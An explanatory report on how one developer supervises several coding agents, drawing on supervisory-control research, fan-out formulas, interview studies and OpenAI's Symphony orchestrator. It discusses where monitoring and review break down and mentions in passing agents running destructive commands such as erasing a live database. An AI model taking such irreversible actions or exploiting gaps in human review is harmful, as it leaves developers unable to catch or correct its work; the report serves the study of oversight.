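# Human Oversight of Many Coding Agents: What One Developer Can Monitor, Adjust and Correct

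## From helper bots to teams of coding agents: the background

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out software tasks, including editing files and running commands. Such agents came into everyday use during 2025, and one developer can now run several at once on the same codebase. The developer therefore spends less time writing code and more time setting goals, watching how agents pursue them, adjusting their behaviour, correcting their mistakes and deciding which results to keep. This supervision is human oversight of coding agents. Its basic difficulty is that a developer can start more agents in seconds but has only so much attention to divide among them, so it matters which parts of the supervision still work when nobody can watch everything.

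### One change, from task to release

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop rejects customers whose address has no house number. Somebody describes the fault in an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests, and a developer assigns the issue to an agent instead of a colleague. This starts a session, which is one continuous run of one agent on one task. GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code, includes a coding agent in its Copilot set of AI tools. According to *The future of agentic coding* (Osmani, 2026), this agent sets up a temporary computing environment, copies the repository (the project's files and their history) and opens a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the shared code as it was.

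The agent then works in a loop, which *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the task description to the language model. The model returns an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record of the session and sends the longer record back to the model. In the shop's case, the agent might search for the code that checks addresses, edit it, run the tests and edit again when one fails. The loop ends when the model's response marks the task as complete.

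A developer can influence this loop in two ways without watching every step. First, the harness can stop before a sensitive action and show a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve that one action. A developer who trusts the agent, or runs it in a sandbox where it can do little harm, can set the harness to accept every action. Second, the harness can load an instruction file, a document kept with the code, with instructions for every agent that works on it. This file is often named AGENTS.md and typically describes the project's layout, usual commands and conventions.

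At the end of the session, the agent saves its edits as commits, which are recorded steps in the project's history. It then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that waits for checks and approval before it joins the shared code. Automated tests check whether the code behaves as the test writers specified. Somebody then reviews the finished work, usually by reading the diff, a line-by-line display of what changed. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reproduces a real case in which a reviewer commented on Copilot's pull request and the agent responded with another commit and a reply. Once the reviewer is satisfied, the developer merges the change into the shared code, and a later release delivers the new version to the shop's customers.

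### From single-purpose bots to whole tasks

Automated accounts were opening pull requests long before language models could write them. Most software relies on packages that other people maintain, and these dependencies go out of date. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate check for new versions and propose updates. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (Fan, Yin and Chen, 2026) describes this work as routine. Each bot responds to a fixed trigger, performs one narrow task and posts a message from a template.

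*An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development* (Erlenhov, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner, 2020) found that developers disagreed about what a bot was. The study drew on interviews with 21 developers and a survey of 111 developers and other IT professionals, 60 of whom had used bots. Of those users, 48% thought mainly of a chat interface, 19% of a tool that handles simple chores unprompted, and 13% of something "smart" that takes on non-trivial work; the rest fitted none of these groups. The smart kind existed only as custom tools inside large companies, and Erlenhov and colleagues noted the lack of a general-purpose one. Trust in bots was also low. Erlenhov and colleagues describe an experiment by Brown and Parnin in which a bot submitted 52 pull requests to open-source projects, which merged two and later reverted both.

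Coding agents filled the gap within a few years. Li and colleagues collected 932,791 pull requests that five agents had written on GitHub up to August 2025 for 72,189 developers, an average of about thirteen per developer. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GitHub counted 110 million such pull requests in September 2026. They made up more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives a lower figure, with 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests carrying a visible sign of an agent. This method misses agents that leave no sign, and Robbes and colleagues point out that developers can switch the signs off. Robbes and colleagues measure the share of projects with any trace of an agent. In a sample of 128,018 GitHub projects, they put it at 22 to 29% in February 2026, and their later update gives 32 to 38% for the end of May.

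Older bots such as Dependabot and Renovate still submit small updates, and Fan and colleagues study which of these updates justify the expense of using a coding agent to repair what they break. "Bot" is therefore best used as the broad term for any automated account or program that acts on a codebase, with coding agents as the most capable kind. A developer may have older bots and coding agents working in the same repository at the same time.

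### The developer as moderator

Treude and Poskitt (2024), in *Bot-Driven Development*, named the person in charge of such a mixture the bot moderator. A moderator sets high-level goals for several bots, monitors how the bots interpret them and intervenes to correct their course. They imagined a live dashboard that shows what each bot is doing and how its actions relate to the project's milestones. In their example, a bug-detection bot starts focusing on cosmetic faults. The moderator notices this on the dashboard and changes the bot's parameters to prioritize severe errors.

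They also expected bots to make many decisions among themselves. A security bot might flag a weakness in a library, a dependency bot might look for a newer version without it, and a performance bot might check whether the update slows the program down. If all three agreed, the update would go ahead. In the longer term, they envisioned bots that build, test and deploy software from a specification, while developers check the general direction from time to time.

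Treude and Poskitt proposed a research agenda; they ran no experiments and built no dashboard. Their open questions included how often bots should interrupt people, how much control developers need over a bot's decisions, and which displays help without adding clutter. Their example is also an easy case, because the fault is visible from a distance, the bot has a setting that fixes it, and little is lost if the moderator notices a day late. But on a dashboard, an agent that has misunderstood the shop's address rules looks the same as one that has understood them. The proposal is a useful list of the moderator's tasks (goals, dashboard, parameters, intervention), and each needs its own evidence.

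### Supervisory control

Some of the relevant ideas predate coding agents by forty years. In the early 1980s, engineers were handing control of aircraft, power stations, undersea vehicles and factory robots to computers, and the people who had steered these machines now supervised the computers. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied this arrangement under the name of supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it strictly as an arrangement in which a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that closes a control loop, meaning that it acts, senses the result and acts again without a person in between. A coding agent closes such a loop when it runs the tests, reads the failures and edits the code again.

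Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five stages. The 1984 text calls the second one "instructing"; later accounts call it teaching.

- **Plan:** decide what the computer should do, including the subgoals.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into commands that the computer can execute.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** break into the loop to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
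- **Learn:** draw on the experience to plan better.

The stages repeat at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals, an intervention leads back to teaching after a longer one, and learning informs the next plan only slowly.

Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a system at once, because the system is complex and acts partly on its own. They added that one supervisor's computer may serve many lower-level controllers. They wanted the system's design to help by giving the supervisor the information needed for a decision and no more, in the most understandable form, raising an alert when something may need attention, and suggesting courses of action or their likely results.

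### How developers supervise agents in practice

The machines Sheridan described mostly executed what a person had specified, whereas a coding agent chooses its own way to the goal. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked whether his five stages still fit. They observed 19 experienced developers in sessions of about 90 minutes. Each developer brought a task from their own project and worked on it with their usual agents for up to about 40 minutes, thinking aloud. The researchers then explained Sheridan's model, told the developers they need not follow it, and had them draw a diagram of how they supervised agents. The researchers derived seven stages from the diagrams and recordings.

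| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits, success criteria and an approach, and revises them until satisfied | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes during the run | Wait, review, or a halt and a new plan |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and turns to something else | Monitor or review |
| Review | Compares the finished work with the intention by reading code, running tests or trying the feature | Teach, manual fix, update assets or the next task |
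| Teach | Tells the agent in a follow-up prompt what to change | Monitor or wait, then review |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Review |
| Update assets (optional) | Records lessons in instruction files and other lasting documents | The next plan |

Initial teaching is now part of planning, because an agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language. Later teaching takes the form of correction. Judging the finished work, which Sheridan counted as part of monitoring, has become a separate stage. One developer explained that this stage is necessary because a plan never includes everything the developer intends, so the agent guesses at the rest, and those guesses are visible only in the result. Sheridan described learning as something that happened in the supervisor's head, but these developers write what they learn in a file for the next session to use.

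Waiting is the stage with no counterpart in Sheridan. One participant used the time to plan and assign the next task, and another watched YouTube. Waiting makes it possible to run several agents, but during that time the developer knows nothing about what a given agent is doing.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that forty minutes is short compared with a real project, and that showing participants Sheridan's model first may have led them to draw something like it. The resemblance to the model is therefore poor evidence. The departures from it deserve more trust, since participants added waiting and separate review even though the diagram they were shown had neither. The study did not measure whether any way of supervising produced better code.

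Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to developers' discussions on Reddit from May to August 2026. In a first sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Review accounted for 366, updating assets for 230, planning for 204, waiting for 74 and monitoring for 73. These counts show what people write about, in threads chosen because they discussed supervision at length. They don't measure how developers spend their time, and a developer may well watch an agent for an hour without posting about it.

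Interviews from a year earlier tilt the same way, though. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke for about an hour each with 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. They found four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** the developer configures the agent before giving it a task, for instance by listing things it may never delete or by maintaining an instruction file.
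- **Joint planning:** developer and agent draft a plan together, and the developer cuts the task into small pieces or writes the crucial lines as a start.
- **Live monitoring:** the developer follows the agent's log or reasoning during the run and stops it if necessary.
- **Later review:** the developer checks the output and has it corrected, often with shortcuts such as taking passed tests as proof of correct code.

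Participants rarely monitored agents live. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked mostly skimmed. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Catching a problem halfway did not always help. One developer said that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

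It is uncertain how far these findings apply to late 2026. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the forms of oversight in the answers follow that order. The tasks were also small. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that nobody watched the agents work because a short job ends before watching becomes worthwhile, and review catches the remaining problems. If they are right, longer tasks should bring more monitoring. Evidence from 2026 suggests this may be wrong, since some of the Reddit posters describe writing a thorough plan so that they can leave agents alone, in one case for days. But neither study compared long tasks with short ones, so the question is open.

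### Three conditions of oversight

A person has oversight of an agent if they can learn what the agent is doing, judge it, and change it in time to matter. These conditions correspond roughly to functions that Sheridan lists in a later, undated essay, *Automation*. Sheridan names diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening, so noticing a problem, working out what is wrong and acting on it are three different jobs.

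To oversee an agent, a developer must know what it did, be able to judge it, and do both in time to act, and any one of these can fail on its own. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month before. The developer had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted to being no judge of Go. An expert who could spot an error at a glance may still miss it when it occurs because they are waiting on another agent. Someone who reads an accurate log of how an agent erased a live database knows what happened and can judge it, but too late to prevent it.

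How soon a developer must step in depends on the action. A faulty line in a pull request does no harm to the shop's customers before it is merged, so a reviewer who arrives two days later can still stop it. A command that deletes data takes effect at once, so it has to be stopped before it runs. The merge step gives developers time to review code changes, which is a large part of why they can skip live monitoring and still have oversight of the code. It doesn't delay the commands that agents run along the way, so developers have to rely on permission prompts, sandboxes and limits set beforehand for those.

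### Pair programming, management and orchestration

Moderation is easily confused with three other activities. The first is pair programming, in which two people work on the same code. The driver types, while the navigator thinks about the wider design, comments and sometimes stops the work. Treude and Poskitt argued that the Copilot of 2024 fitted neither role, since it only offered snippets in response to what the developer wrote. Today's agents can act as drivers, but a moderator oversees several of them and checks each only occasionally, whereas a navigator follows one driver continuously.

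Sheridan and Hennessy trace the term "supervisory control" to an old comparison with managing people, in which staff turn general directives into detailed actions and summarize the results for their supervisor. Work flows between a developer and coding agents in much the same way, but agents don't bring the same background knowledge as human staff. Developers in the Microsoft study found that a colleague fills in what an instruction leaves out, while an agent may fill it in badly, and one of them had started specifying Python even where the language seemed obvious. GitHub's guide for reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, lists other things an agent lacks, including the history of past incidents and any operating constraint that nobody wrote into the repository. A new employee learns these over months, but an agent gets them only if somebody puts them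 where it will read them.

An orchestrator is software that assigns tasks to agents, starts and restarts them, and tracks their state. Osmani instead uses the word for a human who oversees many agents, and calls a human who guides a single agent step by step a "conductor". Confusingly, he also describes a program called Conductor, which runs several agents on one machine, gives each its own working copy of the code so that they do not overwrite one another, and shows which agent is working on what. Such a program can start and track sessions well even when every agent is building the wrong thing. The moderator still has to judge the work, and according to GitHub, the usual sequence of review request, approval and merge breaks down when one developer can start a dozen sessions in a morning.

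## How many agents one person can supervise

The span of supervision is the number of agents one person can run at once without losing quality or throughput. A developer who starts a dozen sessions in a morning may not be able to supervise them all. With ten agents, for example, a developer can keep the work moving by approving every change without judging it. If the developer instead reviews each change carefully, most of the agents sit idle, and little more gets done than with two or three.

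Robotics researchers studied the same problem in the 2000s, when they wanted one operator to direct several robots. Their formula also applies fairly well to coding agents.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a robot ignored by its operator will eventually hit an obstacle or wander into a dead end, so its effectiveness falls with time. They define neglect time as how long the robot can be ignored before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time as how long the operator then needs to get it going again. For a coding agent, neglect time is how long it can work usefully without human attention, and interaction time is how much attention it needs at each visit, including review.

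Each robot alternates between neglect and interaction, and it occupies the operator only during the interaction. Its share of the operator's time is therefore the interaction time divided by the length of the whole cycle. If each robot takes up a fifth of the operator's time, the operator can run five. In general, the number of robots N, which Olsen and Goodrich call the fan-out, is:

N = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

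Suppose the developer of the online shop has several agents fixing separate bugs. Each can work for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of answers and new instructions. A full cycle takes 25 minutes, enough for five visits, so N is 5. But the developer may also need 3 minutes per visit to remember what the agent was doing, or 10 to review its work properly.

| What a visit includes | Minutes per visit | N |
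|---|---|---|
| Answers and instructions | 5 | 20/5 + 1 = 5 |
| The same, plus 3 minutes of switching | 8 | 20/8 + 1 = 3.5 |
| The same, plus 10 minutes of review instead | 15 | 20/15 + 1 = about 2.3 |
| The same, plus switching and review | 18 | 20/18 + 1 = about 2.1 |

The minutes in the table are invented, but the table shows how strongly N depends on what the supervisor does. Proper review cuts N by more than half, even though the agents stay the same.

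The "+1" is the agent the developer is attending to. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* points out that this term depends on whether the machine keeps working while the person attends to it. A car moves while its driver steers, but a factory robot stands still during setup. A coding agent that has finished its task or asked a question also stands still, so if the shop's developer runs five agents, only four are working at any moment.

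Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If one part of a job has to go through a single processor, adding processors can speed up the whole job by at most a factor of one divided by that part's share of the work. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) applies this to agents, treating the developer's judgement as the part that has to go through a single processor. When visits take 5 of every 25 minutes, that share is a fifth, so agents can together produce at most five times as much as one, however many there are. This maximum is the same as N. Adding agents beyond that point only makes each one wait longer. If the developer runs 20 agents and spends 15 minutes on each visit, a full round takes five hours, and each agent works for only 20 minutes of it.

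### Waiting, trust and overlapping work

The formula holds for identical agents that work independently and get help the moment they need it. Real operators are slower than that. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for its operator:

N = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

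A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure both kinds of delay, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour missions. Once a participant turned to a drone, dealing with its problem took 81.5 seconds on average. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the participant was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the participant hadn't noticed the problem. Including waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67%, depending on how the software helped the participants.

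More automation did not remove the problem. The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. The participants who struggled most had software that marked busy periods in advance and suggested changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people tried each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Cummings and Mitchell also offer their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. The main finding is still plausible for coding agents. If the shop's developer takes an average of 5 minutes to notice that an agent has stopped, N falls from 5 to 3.

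Even an accurate N is too high as a target, because it leaves the developer no slack. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, a developer whose agents each need 5 minutes of attention in every 25 should run three agents (60% busy), not four (80%). Slack also matters because several agents can need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper with similar arithmetic, estimates that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but notes that such averages don't limit how many robots need help at the same moment.

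Olsen and Wood tested the basic idea with simulated robots in mazes. Eight people raced against each other, each with 18 robots available. They kept an average of 1.5 robots going at once when using the simplest kind, and 5.1 when using a kind that planned its own way around nearby obstacles. In less cluttered mazes, the average for the more capable kind rose to 9.1. As expected from the formula, one person can run more machines at once when the machines are more capable or the tasks are easier.

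Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. This gave too high a figure, because real users stepped in earlier when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to cope. Tests of how long a coding agent can run alone probably overstate its neglect time for the same reason. Olsen and Wood also ran one kind of robot at different speeds, and the effort per robot was about 40% higher when participants kept 4.4 robots going than when they kept 1.6. They attributed this to the extra work of monitoring and switching. If they are right, interaction time grows with the number of agents, and an estimate that treats it as constant will overstate how many agents one person can supervise.

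Independence is probably the assumption that fits coding agents worst, since they often work on the same code. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding sessions at once. Eleven divided up the code and tasks to keep agents from touching each other's work. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes in the same repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

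### Why longer runs may not raise the span

Some coding agents now run for hours or days without help, but the number one person can supervise may not grow in proportion. Olsen and Goodrich argue that neglect time and interaction effort are not independent. They imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It can work alone for a long time, but writing the orders takes so long that the operator gains nothing.

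With coding agents, the main link between the two is review, because a longer run usually leaves more to check. The consequence takes one line of algebra, which is not in the robot papers. Suppose that interaction time is a fixed fraction r of neglect time. Then:

N = neglect time / (r × neglect time) + 1 = 1/r + 1

If the attention an agent needs grows in proportion to its neglect time (how long it runs unattended), longer runs don't increase N, the number of agents one person can supervise. If every hour of an agent's work requires 15 minutes of attention, N is 5 whether the agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, or runs for eight hours and then needs two hours.

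However, each visit also includes some fixed time, because remembering the task takes about as long after a short run as after a long one. If switching adds 3 minutes to the same quarter of the run time, N is 3.5 for runs of 20 minutes, 4.3 for runs of an hour and 4.8 for runs of four hours, and it stays below 5 however long the runs are. Longer runs help by making visits rarer, and Osmani's advice to let finished work pile up and review it in one sitting has a similar effect, but neither can raise N past the limit set by review time.

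Whether r stays fixed is an empirical question. It could fall with longer runs, as when an agent experiments all night and ends up with a ten-line fix. It could also rise, because one large change with many interacting parts may be harder to judge than several small ones. Developers also have some influence over r. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, lists work that adds little to the reviewer's load: research that leaves no code to keep, small maintenance jobs, and changes built to his own detailed specification. He finds the last kind quicker to review because he has already decided what to build and how.

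But a developer can also lower r by reading less carefully, and the formula then gives the same larger N. N can also rise without any gain in productivity. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, a slower language model would let a developer run more agents without getting more done.

### How many agents developers run

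Most people who run agents in parallel keep to a handful. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that most OpenAI engineers using Codex, the company's coding agent, could comfortably manage three to five sessions at a time. Beyond that, productivity dropped, and engineers forgot which session was doing what. Of the 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed, eight said three sessions were typical. The interviewees' personal maximums ranged from three to eight, and one participant also delegated small, isolated issues across 20 sessions in the cloud.

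Long and colleagues sought people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, so their typical figure of three partly reflects whom they asked. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* used 30 days of data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at once, 11.4% peaked at three and 4.7% reached four or more. Stack Overflow's May 2026 survey, *Agents on a leash*, found that 63% of technologists rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and that working with a single agent was the usual arrangement.

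Some practitioners put the limit lower than OpenAI does. LeadDev's *The rise of coding with parallel agents* (2025) quotes Olga Kundzich, chief technology officer of the software company Moderne, who thinks a developer can manage "a couple of parallel sessions at most". She reasons that the developer has to plan with each agent, answer its questions and review its finished work, all of which are part of interaction time.

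The number of agents one person can supervise may depend more on the person than on the agents. Gergely Orosz notes in *New trend* that the senior engineers who do most of a team's code review already follow two to five streams of work by colleagues. He suspects that they will adapt to parallel agents most easily, and the only people he had heard of using them successfully were senior.

None of these figures shows how many agents a developer can supervise before the quality of the work begins to fall. OpenAI's figure describes comfort, Jellyfish's describes peak use, and most of Long and colleagues' figures describe habits. The figures don't confirm the formula either. OpenAI's three to five looks close to the 3.5 and 5 in the table, but that match depends on the minutes chosen for the table. A real test would record each developer's neglect and interaction times, then add agents until the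 reviews got worse. Habits can also change with the tools. In a later experiment by Long and colleagues, participants used more agents at their peak (3.25 instead of 2.31 on average) when they had software for planning and monitoring.

### Switching and fatigue

Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience, can start four agents on four different problems, and by 11 in the morning he is "wiped out for the day" (Willison, 2026, *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*). In February 2026, he lost track of a feature. He knew it had existed the day before but could not find which copy of the code it was in. His computer had crashed and deleted the files, and he recovered them from an agent's session logs.

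Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, puts his own ceiling at three to four agents. He finds that part of his attention stays on agents he isn't checking, because one left alone for twenty minutes may be going wrong, and that this worry grows with each agent. The formula leaves this out, since it assumes that an agent takes none of the supervisor's attention between checks.

Before starting any agents, Osmani now decides how long the session will last. For a two-hour session with three agents, he chooses tasks whose results he can review in thirty minutes each, for a total of an hour and a half of review. By the formula, he could run five such agents. He also finds that the scope of each task matters more than the number of agents, because two new architectural problems tire him faster than four routine migrations.

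In the same interview, Willison also says that interruptions disrupt him much less than they used to. He once needed uninterrupted blocks of two to four hours to program, but now he needs only a couple of minutes now and then to tell an agent what to do next. These accounts are compatible if giving the next instruction takes little effort and judging four unrelated pieces of work takes a lot. They come from two enthusiastic users and are not quite independent, since Osmani's essay starts from Willison's remark.

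There is little measured evidence on how long switching takes. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to know how long an operator needs to understand a drone's situation again, but their software could record only which drone the operator had selected, not when the operator had understood the problem. Long and colleagues asked their 16 participants about their usual work before the experiment, and 14 said they found switching between sessions mentally taxing. Their answers show that the difficulty is common but not how many minutes a switch takes, so the 3 minutes in the table are still a guess.

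In a larger survey, Boston Consulting Group asked 1,488 full-time workers in the United States about their use of AI tools. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives their self-rated productivity, on a scale from 1 to 5, as 3.3 with one tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. Fortune (2026) reports that productivity "plummeted" among workers who used four or more tools, but they still rated themselves above those who used one. According to The Decoder, workers whose jobs demanded a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The survey counted tools, not agents, and people in demanding jobs may simply both use more tools and feel more tired.

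If a developer avoids switching by giving all requests to one agent in one session, the agent has to switch between tasks instead. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compared seven coding agents on the same tasks with and without other unfinished work in between. The agents completed 11.5 percentage points fewer of the tasks when they had to switch, and at higher cost.

### Symphony: supervising tasks instead of sessions

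OpenAI's engineers responded to the limit of three to five sessions by changing what they supervised. Kotliarskyi and colleagues had set up a project in which Codex wrote every line of code. Once that worked, switching between sessions became the bottleneck, so they built Symphony, an orchestrator that takes its work from an issue tracker. They published it as a specification in April 2026.

Symphony checks the board at regular intervals and gives each open task its own agent and workspace, up to a limit the team sets in a configuration file. If an agent crashes or stalls, Symphony restarts it. Agents start a task only after any task it depends on is complete. At OpenAI, for example, agents waited to upgrade React, a library for building web pages, until the project had moved to a new build tool. Agents can also add tasks to the board when they notice a problem outside their current job.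 People describe the work at the start and review the results at the end. A product manager or designer can file a request without touching the code, and gets back a review package that includes a video of the new feature in use.

In the formula's terms, Symphony reduces interaction time because engineers no longer have to remember which terminal holds which task or nudge a stalled agent. The drawback is that they can no longer steer an agent during its run, and Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge that some results were not at all what they wanted. In response, they improved the tests, documentation and tools so that the next attempt would succeed, rather than repairing the code by hand. Engineers still use interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and work that needs expert judgement, and Symphony lets them concentrate on one such problem at a time.

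On some teams at OpenAI, the number of merged pull requests rose by 500% in the first three weeks. This figure does not measure how useful the changes were or how many contained mistakes. Kotliarskyi and colleagues give no starting number, no figures for the other teams and no data on defects or reverted changes, and OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells Codex. One task can also lead to several pull requests, so their number is not a consistent measure of work done. Engineers also began to file speculative tasks that they would not have bothered with before, once trying out an idea took almost no effort.

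If human attention was the bottleneck, as Kotliarskyi and colleagues write, and the same engineers worked the same hours, then each merged change received about a sixth as much attention as before. Part of that reduction presumably came from Symphony taking over restarts and reminders. But if a developer spends 5 minutes steering an agent and 10 minutes reviewing its work, eliminating the steering would raise output by only half. For output to rise sixfold, either steering had taken up most of the engineers' time or review became much shorter. Shorter review could be harmless if the changes were smaller or automated tests did more of the checking, but harmful if people looked less closely. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

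### Agents running, attended to and understood

The number of agents someone reports running can mean different things. Willison considers the phrase "11 AI agents" about as informative as a count of browser tabs.

The number of agents running depends mainly on money and computing power. Willison describes an experiment in which Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor, had hundreds of agents build a web browser for nearly a week. They wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser worked when Willison tried it, apart from some display errors, but nobody could have followed what each agent was doing. On a smaller scale, *Glite ARF* (2026) describes a research project that ran twelve sessions at once on a single computer, with automatic checks between the stages of each task.

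The number of agents a person attends to includes only those that get the person's answers, corrections and review soon enough to keep working well. The fan-out formula estimates this number, and OpenAI's engineers were referring to it when they said three to five. It can be much smaller than the number of agents running, because an agent may wait an hour before anyone sees its question.

The number of agents whose work the developer understands can be smaller still. Osmani observes that people can supervise more agents than they can deeply understand, and that their knowledge of the code falls further behind with each agent they add. He knows the experience of starting with two agents, adding a third and a fourth, and by noon accepting output without careful review while feeling productive. Such a developer still knows roughly what the agents are doing and can stop them in time, but can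 no longer judge their work, which oversight requires.

The gap between these numbers depends on the tasks. Willison once ran six agents at the same time, all with the same instructions for updating six similar projects, so he had to understand the job only once to judge all six results. The participant with 20 cloud sessions likewise chose small, separate issues. When agents work on unrelated problems, the developer has to learn a new situation for each one. In October 2025, a few weeks after he began working with parallel agents, Willison wrote that he could start plenty of side tasks but could review and merge only one significant change at a time.

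## Stating goals that many agents can follow

Willison finds an agent's changes quicker to review when he has specified them himself. So what a developer writes before an agent starts affects how much attention the agent needs later. This matters more with several agents, because the developer is usually busy with another agent when one has to guess what a request meant.

### Goals, instructions, constraints and acceptance tests

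Suppose the online shop has an importer, a program that loads suppliers' price lists into the shop's database every night. It sometimes fails, and the developer wants an agent to fix it. The request can contain four kinds of statement:

- **Goal:** the result the developer wants, such as current prices in the shop every morning.
- **Instruction:** a step the agent should take, such as retrying a failed download three times.
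- **Constraint:** a limit on how the agent may reach the goal, such as leaving the database's structure alone.
- **Acceptance test:** a check that decides whether the work counts as done, such as loading a sample file and comparing the database with the expected prices.

None of these can replace the others. An agent can add the three retries and still leave yesterday's prices in the shop if the supplier's file is damaged. An agent can satisfy every constraint by doing nothing. The sample file may load correctly while real files, which are longer and messier, fail.

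### Rewriting a vague request

Agents could meet the goal "Make the importer reliable" in incompatible ways. One agent might make the importer stop at the first faulty row so that no wrong price gets in. Another might make it ignore all errors so that it never crashes, but then prices would go missing without anyone noticing. The developer can narrow the request down in five steps.

| Step | What the developer writes | What this rules out |
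|---|---|---|
| Goal | Every valid row in a supplier's file reaches the database exactly once, even if the connection drops. Staff learn about every row that does not. | An importer that never crashes because it hides its errors |
| Non-goals | Do not make the importer faster, add file formats or rewrite the code that reads the files. | Extra work that somebody has to review |
| Allowed files | Change only the importer's folder and its tests. | Side effects on the checkout page |
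| Expected behaviour | Skip a row without a price and list it in a report. After three failed connections, stop, and continue from the last saved row on the next run. | A separate guess by the agent on each point |
| Test of completion | Load 1,000 rows, ten of them without a price, and cut the connection after row 400. After a second run, the database holds 990 rows and no duplicates, the report lists the other ten, and all older tests pass. | Stopping when the code merely looks finished |

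The expected behaviour usually takes the most thought, because the developer has to decide what the request left open. Long and colleagues use a similar case to present ParallelPilot, their tool for planning and monitoring parallel sessions. An agent adding retries to a data importer stops to ask whether to abandon the import or skip the record once the retries run out. Later it asks whether skipped records should count as errors. If the plan had answered both questions, the agent would not have had to wait for replies.

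The other steps resemble practices that Park and colleagues found in their full set of 102 Reddit threads. One developer stated non-goals in the form "do not rewrite y". Another wrote a "change contract" listing the allowed files, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch. A third recommended defining "done" in one line, as a particular test passing and nothing changing outside a particular file. Anything else the agent starts on then counts as a detour. Developers also described the solution itself. One wrote pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language) for the agent to fill in, and said this also guaranteed that they knew the code's design.

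### Why supervision moves into the plan

The plan is also the agent's first instruction, so the more it settles, the less the developer has to explain during the run or correct afterwards. That is why some Reddit posters could leave their agents alone after planning thoroughly. One wrote that an agent could finish the whole job in a single pass if the plan for the architecture and tests was tight enough.

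Developers also use agents to find gaps in a plan. Some have an agent interview them about missing details. Others have two models plan the same task and combine the results, or have one model criticize another's plan until the two agree. The interview is probably better for uncovering unstated wishes, since two models can agree on a plan that leaves out something only the developer knows.

Planning counts as interaction time, so an hour of planning that saves only half an hour of review lowers the span of supervision. Planning still has two advantages over correction. The developer can choose when to plan, whereas an agent's question may come at any moment, and one plan can serve several agents. Park and colleagues leave the question of whether more planning reduces later correction for future studies.

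### What goes without saying

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found it hard to know how specific to be. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may take this literally and hard-code the stop, when a programmer would have seen that its length should be adjustable. Experienced developers also take for granted that code should be secure, fast and easy to maintain, but an agent may overlook these requirements if the plan omits them.

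At some point, explaining a task takes more effort than the agent saves, so writing everything down isn't practical. The interviewees' rule of thumb was to say little where a standard solution exists and a lot where the right behaviour depends on local circumstances. To apply this rule, a developer needs to know which circumstances are local and what agents usually get wrong. One interviewee found it difficult to describe the program coherently in the roughly 15 seconds spent on a prompt.

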